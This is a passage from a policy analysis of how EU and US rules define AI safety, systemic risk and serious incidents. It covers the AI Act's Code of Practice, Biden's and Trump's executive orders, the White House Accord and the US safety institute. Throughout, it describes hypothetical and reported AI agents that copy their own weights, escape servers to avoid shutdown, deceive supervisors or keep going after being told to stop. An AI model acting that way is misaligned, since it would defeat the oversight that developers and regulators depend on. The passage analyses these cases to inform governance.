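The omnibus also delayed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, the EU can enforce its rules on systemic risk but not most of its rules on biased hiring software. The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, and the omnibus extended them to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

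### Systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of either the models' reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on a model.

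This definition is far more open than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It has no casualty threshold or list of scenarios, and the harm need not come from a single incident. Ten thousand small frauds could together qualify, as could widespread misinformation.

The most restrictive words in the definition are "specific to". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A risk that older, weaker models pose just as much is hard to call specific to those capabilities. Bias may therefore fall outside the definition, even though fundamental rights are on the harm list. Loss of control fits more easily, because a model generally needs advanced capabilities to evade people who are trying to stop it. The phrase has much the same effect as "marginal risk" in California.

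The phrase about the value chain fits loss of control less well. A model that escapes from its developer's servers before release has no customers yet, so a lawyer could argue that the danger does not spread through any value chain. Recital 110 of the Act supports the opposite reading, because it lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention, along with models that copy themselves. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU laws but do not create duties of their own. Even so, the Act refers to alignment explicitly, which the American state laws do not.

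The coverage test is simpler. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws. The hypothetical agent that ran for nine days, whose training took 5 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the EU threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold.

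The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter think the threshold is becoming outdated. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggest hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures of capability as well. The Commission can change the number without a new law, while its counterparts in California cannot.

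### From an open phrase to four named risks

A company would struggle to work out which risks to test for from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts drafted it with about 1,000 participants. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

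The chapter identifies risks in two ways, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. Companies first draw up their own list from broad types of risk, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. They must then add four specified risks, whatever their own analysis has found:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

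This second route matters most for loss of control. A company that considers the danger remote must still include it on the list, whereas under the Act's wording alone it might have left it off. The four risks also include harmful manipulation, which California, New York and Illinois all omitted. Bias and privacy are not among the four, so a company has to consider them only under the broader types of risk.

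Industry had considerable influence on the code. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that large technology companies had weakened the drafts. Nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were American companies, while civil society groups had less access. The Commission maintained that all participants had equal opportunities. Loss of control remained on the final list of risks.

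### What a signatory has to do

A signatory developing an agent that can work unsupervised for days first needs a written framework. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires this framework to include tiered criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the safeguards required at each tier, and an estimate of when the company's models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

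The company then identifies the agent's risks. Loss of control is on the list automatically, and the company has to write scenarios for it, such as one in which the agent copies itself to rented servers to avoid being shut down.

The next step is analysis, in which the company gathers general evidence, such as past incidents and forecasts, then tests the model and estimates the risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the company must look beyond capabilities to propensities (what the model tends to do) and affordances (what it has access to). In this case, testers might ask whether the agent can copy its own weights, whether it tends to resist being stopped, and whether it can reach the internet. Alignment matters here because a misaligned agent may have dangerous propensities. The code treats misalignment as a source of risk but does not require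 companies to solve it.

The company now compares its estimate with its own criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as cutting off internet access, and assess the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The company reports its measures to the AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks from one of its models are no longer acceptable.

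A company could set itself lenient thresholds under either the code or SB 53, but only the code requires it to keep adding safeguards until it can justify calling the risk acceptable.

The code also addresses two common weaknesses in safety definitions. It invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment", which helps with dangers that are hard to test, such as loss of control. It also includes a purpose clause, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends, under which readers should interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

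### Who signed and what a signature is worth

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

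A company that does not sign the code is still subject to the Act. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in Europe, it must assess and mitigate that risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that non-signatories must demonstrate compliance by other means. However, the code's list of four risks does not automatically bind them. A non-signatory could argue that its model poses no systemic risk from loss of control, and the AI Office would have to rely on the much vaguer wording of Article 3(65) to respond.

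Signing the code brings some benefits. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

But following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to Samwald and colleagues. The omnibus described such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve them through a formal implementing act. So although the code's list of four risks influences the companies that signed it, the list is not a statutory definition.

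### Serious incidents

Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of these outcomes, whether directly or not:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
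- serious harm to property or the environment

The list of harms is broad. A single death is enough, and illegal discrimination by an AI system could count even if nobody is physically hurt. But the harm must already have happened. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act also included incidents that "might have led or might lead" to serious harm, and legislators dropped those words. The nine-day escape hurt nobody, so it probably does not meet the final definition, though it could have met the original one.

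Another difficulty is that the definition refers to AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component inside it. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. When legislators added some, they applied the existing definition to model providers without rewriting it, and it does not fit them very well. If thieves copy a model's weights, for example, no AI system has necessarily malfunctioned. If a model causes harm inside another company's product, that company may hold much of the evidence.

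The code partly fixes this. Signatories must set up ways to track information about incidents in advance because, as Samwald and colleagues warn, it may be lost or scattered by the time a provider learns of an incident. Signatories also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the model copying out its own weights. A signatory would therefore very likely have to report the nine-day escape, if the Act applies to a model still in testing.

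### Research and testing before release

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to models before their release. Article 2 exempts AI systems and models developed solely for scientific research, as well as "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before they go on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their market release. A separate exemption covers AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

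The research exemptions make sense for a university laboratory or a small company with no product yet. They are harder to defend for frontier models, which can be dangerous while their developers are still testing them, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

The Act's exemption for testing does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", which it defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data and check compliance. That definition describes a planned trial, so it may not cover an agent that breaks out of a simulated environment without anyone planning it. Internal use of a model may also fall outside the Act. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system "in the Union", which would not obviously cover an American company using an unreleased model at its headquarters in California.

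There are also good arguments for applying the Act before release. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. The code applies throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and requires a full risk assessment before release. These provisions would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

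One way to reconcile the provisions is to apply the duties to the development of any model that later goes on sale in the EU. A company could then use its most capable model only internally, outside Europe, and have no duties under the Act for that model. The question matters in practice. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

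### Staff and contracts

The Commission has an AI safety unit within the AI Office, though the Act may not define "AI safety". Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the unit has over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure in July 2026. A year earlier, the people who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff. They pointed out that the UK institute had recruited leading experts from AI companies by paying more and hiring faster, even though it has no regulation to enforce.

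The omnibus now requires that the office have "adequate resources", but it does not specify an amount and leaves the normal budget process in place. In the same month, the AI Office (2026) advertised for technology specialists and other staff to strengthen supervision and enforcement.

The office also pays outside experts. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth €9,080,000 in total. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025) divides them into six lots. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

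| Lot | Subject | Place in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | One of the four specified risks |
| 2 | Cyber offence | One of the four specified risks |
| 3 | Loss of control | One of the four specified risks |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | One of the four specified risks |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes | Covered only by the broader types of risk |
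| 6 | Software and methods for evaluating agents | A tool for testing several risks |

The match is close. For each of the first five subjects, contractors run workshops with the AI Office to model the risk and set thresholds, build private tests for the Commission, and brief it on new developments. They may also red-team models, attacking them to find weaknesses. The tender notice does not give a value for each lot. An even split would give each lot about €1.5 million, but the tasks vary, so the amount for loss of control could be quite different.

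MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) recorded the opening of the tender on 2 May. The final code came out more than two months later, so the dates do not support the idea that its definition directed the money. Officials more likely took both lists from the same drafting process. There is a stronger case that the Act itself shaped the spending, because the tender relies on the office's legal powers to monitor general-purpose models and investigate systemic risks. Projects on unrelated kinds of safety would not have qualified.

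The awards show that such a definition benefits organisations that specialise in risks from advanced AI. A consortium led by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI won the first lot, according to one of its members, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026). Other members include SaferAI and GovAI, which also specialise in these risks. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) describes the policy consultancy's part in the lot on sociotechnical risks. That lot opened the programme to researchers who study AI's effects on society. Without it, the programme might have paid only for work on the code's four risks.

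### Powers since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

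The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn about near misses that companies do not have to report.

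The omnibus left the definitions of "systemic risk" and "serious incident" unchanged, but it made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can therefore examine a chatbot or agent together with the model inside it. This should reduce the trouble caused by the Act's distinction between models and systems, although national authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure.

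For these systems, the office can order companies to preserve data, and it can make their promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Its officials can also inspect business premises, question staff and seal records. But they can enter only premises inside the EU, and the largest American developers do much of their training and testing elsewhere.

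## US presidential orders from 2023 to 2026

A president can direct federal agencies without waiting for Congress, and the next president can cancel those directions in a day. Official definitions of AI safety have therefore changed faster in executive orders than in statutes. President Biden's 2023 order treated a model's ability to escape human control as a reason for companies to report to the government. President Trump revoked that order in 2025 and replaced it in June 2026 with a voluntary scheme based on a model's ability to hack.

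### Biden's dual-use foundation models

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* shows that the order covered subjects well beyond frontier models. The order did not define "AI safety". Its most important definition for frontier models was that of a "dual-use foundation model".

Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

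- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The definition therefore covered loss of control as well as two kinds of misuse. It had no severity threshold and did not require that anyone had been hurt, because it concerned what a model could do. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model. The third example was more restrictive because it referred to deception, so a model that openly ignored an order to stop would not match it. The list was only illustrative, however, and the general wording might still have covered such a model.

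Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-team tests. Until federal testing guidance was ready, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. California's SB 53 does nearly the opposite by exempting deception that a developer's own evaluation brings out. But Biden's order covered only tests that companies had run, so a developer that never checked for self-replication had no such results to report.

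The wording about deception also had little effect on who had to report. Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, the duty applied only above the order's computing thresholds, which for most models meant 10^26 operations. The hypothetical agent that ran for nine days was built on a model trained with half that amount, so its developer would not have had to report, however well the agent deceived people.

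### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. The revocation ended the order's reporting duties. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter but had not finalised it. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately agreed to give NIST, the department's standards agency, access to major new models. Those agreements were voluntary and did not depend on the order's definition.

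Three days later Trump signed another order, which called for an AI action plan. The order's policy statement, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces in its notes to the US Code, lists human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as aims, but not safety.

The plan came out on July 23, 2025, and officials expected to carry it out over the next six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. It kept some of the safety agenda despite the revocation. One section recommended investing in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the US institute and the National Science Foundation as partners. The plan also recommended giving these subjects priority in the next national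 plan for AI research, and testing frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons.

The plan justified this research on military grounds. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. Research on loss of control could therefore still fit federal policy if it also helped make AI dependable for the armed forces.

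The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. An order issued with the plan required agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality" first. Federal policy thus dropped much of the broad definition of safety but kept some technical work on control. However, the plan could only recommend research, which Congress would still have to fund, and it created no reporting duty to replace Biden's.

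### The June 2026 order

Trump was due to sign the next major order on May 21, 2026, but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. He signed a later version privately on June 2. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, describes that version as scaled back.

The clearest change was a shorter period of government access to new models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government would have requested 90 days under an earlier draft, but would request about a month under the final order. Little else seems to have changed, since the legal publication Lawfare calls the text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on May 22. Some officials had earlier likened the planned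 scheme to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the May draft and the final order rule out mandatory licensing.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies its main provisions to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA, the main American signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials. NIST has only a consulting role.

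A developer that wants to take part can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, which might include critical infrastructure companies that could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the 30 days come before this limited release, so the government may see a model well before the public does.

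| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | dual-use foundation models | covered frontier models |
| Coverage test | 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models, until Commerce set other conditions | a classified threshold |
| Dangers named in the test or definition | weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control and other serious risks | advanced cyber capabilities |
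| Who sets the line | the Commerce Department | the director of the NSA |
| What developers do | must report plans, security measures and test results | may offer early access |

Measuring capability has an advantage over counting training operations because it can catch a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking. A secret threshold may also be harder to game than the published export limits that Nvidia designed its chips around.

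A company can check whether its model meets a computing threshold by counting its own training operations, but under this scheme it has to ask the government whether the model is covered. Latham & Watkins warns that the threshold may never become public. Outsiders could not then tell whether the NSA had set it too high or moved it to suit a particular company. The firm expects the scheme to cover few models beyond those that already meet the computing thresholds in state and EU law.

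### A model that cannot hack but will not stop

Suppose a company builds a model to run chemistry experiments. The model is mediocre at finding software flaws, but in trials it hides its actions from its supervisors and continues after they tell it to stop. If its training took more than 10^26 operations, Biden's order would have required the company to report its plans and the relevant test results. The June order's threshold measures only cyber capability, so it would cover an entirely obedient model that is excellent at hacking but not this one. The company can release this model without any federal review, and the voluntary scheme gives the company no way to submit it on other grounds.

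This gap is probably smaller in practice than on paper. A model often has to get past security to copy itself to another computer, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach were dangerous largely because they could get past it. A good cyber test should therefore catch many of the models most able to escape, but it would not measure whether they are inclined to. It would also miss a model that escapes oversight by misleading its supervisors, or one that people have trusted with so much access that it doesn't need to break in.

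Even when a model is covered, the order does not specify what officials should look for during their 30 days. They could check whether the model obeys shutdown instructions, but the order does not require it.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued a few days later, deals with controllability more directly. It requires that AI systems adopted by national security agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The uncontrollable chemistry model would fail that test if the Pentagon wanted to buy it, but it could still be sold to everyone else. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) treats the order and the memorandum together as a turn towards caution. That seems right compared with 2025, but the caution about products for the public is almost entirely about cyberattacks.

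The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as "encoding alignment with human values", to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. The order's spending provisions fit this description. It directed the White House budget office to determine within 30 days whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection", and it expanded a federal hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists. It made no similar provision for research on interpretability or control, so a laboratory that studies deceptive models would need other funding.

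The order may involve only modest sums. It relies on money Congress has already approved, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse it must set up to share information about software flaws.

The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. This provision addresses misuse and assumes a human offender. It is harder to apply when an AI agent breaks in without being asked to, because liability under the statutes the provision names generally depends on what a person knew or intended.

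The scheme is voluntary, so its definition does not guarantee that developers will show the government anything. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if large developers stay out, if officials draw the criteria narrowly or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. The public could not judge the criteria. More than a month after the deadline, a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

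The administration has not always relied on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a far stronger step than anything the June order provides for. This is some evidence for the view that definitions follow decisions, because officials who were worried enough about a model acted through other means, and their concern, hacking, is also the one in the order.

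### Renaming artificial intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not use the term as AI researchers usually do, to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. Much of the literature on loss of control is about such systems.

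The executive order defines "Super Intelligence" using the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence. This covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of "human-defined objectives", including a spam filter. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and that federal law covers the same technologies as before.

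The order could eventually have a larger effect because it directs Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to propose legislative language defining SI, including possible changes to the legal definition of AI. Only Congress could put such a definition into law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Kratsios had 60 days, which put the deadline at November 28. It is unclear whether he met it or what he proposed.

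The wording of a new definition would matter because several research programmes depend on the current definition. Wiley names the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise AI work at NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If the new definition changed only the name, these programmes could continue unchanged. If it covered only systems near or above human ability, research on simpler systems, such as biased hiring software, might lose its legal basis, while research on loss of control would be at much less risk.

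So far the order has mostly changed labels, and not consistently. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that half of the 12 projects from the department's Office of Science still had "AI" in their descriptions. A State Department web page on Pax Silica, a programme to protect AI supply chains, used both terms. NIST said it was updating its communications.

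Governor Newsom told California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted on December 1 that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that had reached or nearly reached superintelligence. His usage would at least keep a separate term for the systems that worry researchers most, whereas under the order's usage, a law on "the risks of Super Intelligence" could cover almost any software that makes predictions.

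### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump also published a safety agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the agreement's title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and notes that it, too, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The agreement is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

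The Accord has four layers of control and audit. It originally set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December after meeting a White House task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a plan and timetable | December 31, 2026 |
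| | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal oversight | Form a team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| External audit | Hire an auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

Unlike the June order, the Accord explicitly mentions alignment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that companies are to adopt controls that monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, and to give their oversight staff enough power to ensure that models "do not hack". The Accord therefore covers misalignment and at least one form of loss of control. A company's alignment controls ought to catch cases like the deceptive chemistry model, which the NSA's test would miss.

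However, these words do not define the risks. The commitments set no severity threshold or required level of model alignment, and hacking is the only harmful behaviour they single out. Each company decides whether its controls also cover biological weapons, persuasion or bias.

Supporters see this flexibility as a strength. Frontier models change within months, and researchers still disagree about how to measure alignment, so a detailed federal standard might soon require the wrong tests. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier congressional report on AI. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump argued outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each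 other".

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement "a start" and said more could follow. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also considers the agreement a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

The case against the Accord is that companies choose both the standard and the evidence that they have met it. A company could report good results on alignment because its model politely follows instructions in ordinary use, without testing whether the model would deceive its supervisors. Companies also write their own frameworks under California's law, but that law specifies the risks and backs the frameworks with fines. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism.

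Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. News from the day of the signing gave his view some support. Duball cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. The Accord's promise to empower oversight staff is meant to address this problem, but it depends on the same executives to keep it.

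An external auditor could partly offset this vagueness by insisting on demanding tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists audits among the agreement's main features. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, so some auditors may start work with no finished standard to check. Stan adds that the companies have set no deadline for the audits.

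## The US safety institute and its two changes of name

The federal office that tests frontier models is a small unit inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It could help write the standard that the Accord's auditors lack, but it has no power to make companies follow it. The office opened under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. After Trump's order on "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The first renaming came with a new charter that left out safety, and the second barely changed that charter. The institute's most direct work on loss of control appeared in October 2026, although its charter does not mention the subject.

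### From safety to security

The AI Safety Institute published its vision in May 2024. Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices and support other organisations working on safety. Its wide view of risk included threats to individual rights, public safety and national security.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, replaced this vision a year later. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security". The statement also set out a new charter with six tasks. The current version of the charter, on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the same six.

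| | 2024 vision | 2025 charter, kept in 2026 with "SI" for "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security |
| Guidance | Safety practices | Security guidelines and voluntary standards |
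| Foreign AI | Not among the goals | Evaluate adversaries' systems, track their adoption and look for hidden flaws |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and secure US dominance of standards |

None of the six tasks contains the word "safety". They also no longer mention individual rights or the general aim of mitigating AI's risks, although the institute must still help to improve the security of AI systems. The 2026 text also drops two references to a NIST laboratory. The tasks themselves are unchanged, since "super intelligence" is only a new label here.

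Observers disagreed about what the 2025 change meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

Carvao seems right about the text, and MacKenzie about much of the daily work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the institute was expected to turn from safety to acceleration, yet it kept testing models. Some of its staff also stayed. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety according to Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The old institute's work had also been narrower than its vision. Its main guidelines for developers,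 which reached a second draft in January 2025, were about misuse.

### Does "such as" leave room for loss of control?

The institute's second task contains the most important wording for loss of control. The task is to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

"Such as" introduces examples, so the list is not exhaustive, and a focus on some risks does not rule out work on others. Cybersecurity is also broad enough to include an agent that breaks into a computer without being asked to.

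On the other hand, all three examples are areas in which a person might misuse a model. Lawyers often interpret an open list in light of the items on it, so radiological weapons would fit more easily than a model that ignores an order to stop. The task also concerns capabilities, whereas the danger of losing control depends partly on what a model tends to do. Another task does mention "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems, so it would cover a Chinese model that secretly deceived its users but not an American one.

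The word "demonstrable" is probably a bigger obstacle than the list. In 2025, an official who wanted to avoid the subject of loss of control could have pointed out that most of the evidence on it came from laboratory experiments. The Hugging Face breach has made that argument much harder to make.

No court is likely to settle the question, because the charter is a policy statement, not a statute. The institute's managers and the politicians above them decide what it means. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican and one of the institute's main supporters in Congress, already reads the charter broadly. At a hearing in July 2026, he called the breach a "loss of control at OpenAI" that underscored the urgency of the institute's mission, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

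### What the institute has published

In March 2026, NIST presented the institute's five focus areas to an advisory committee: the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The institute's national security tests covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, which closely match the charter's examples.

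The institute's main publications since 2025, most of them on a list that NIST maintains, follow a similar pattern.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Second draft of guidelines for developers | Misuse |
| January 2025 | Experiments on hijacking AI agents | Attacks on AI systems |
| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models | Chinese AI |
| November 2025 | Research on models that cheat in evaluations | Measurement, with a bearing on alignment |
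| Early 2026 | Draft practices for automated evaluations, and papers on statistics and monitoring | Measurement |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese AI |
| June or July 2026 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Chinese AI |
| July 2026 | Assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Chinese AI |
| August to October 2026 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Chinese AI |
| October 2026 | Practices for incidents in training and evaluation | Loss of control |
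| November 2026 | Draft practices for measuring "uplift" | Misuse |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what the institute's cyber tests measure. Evaluators told the model to attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

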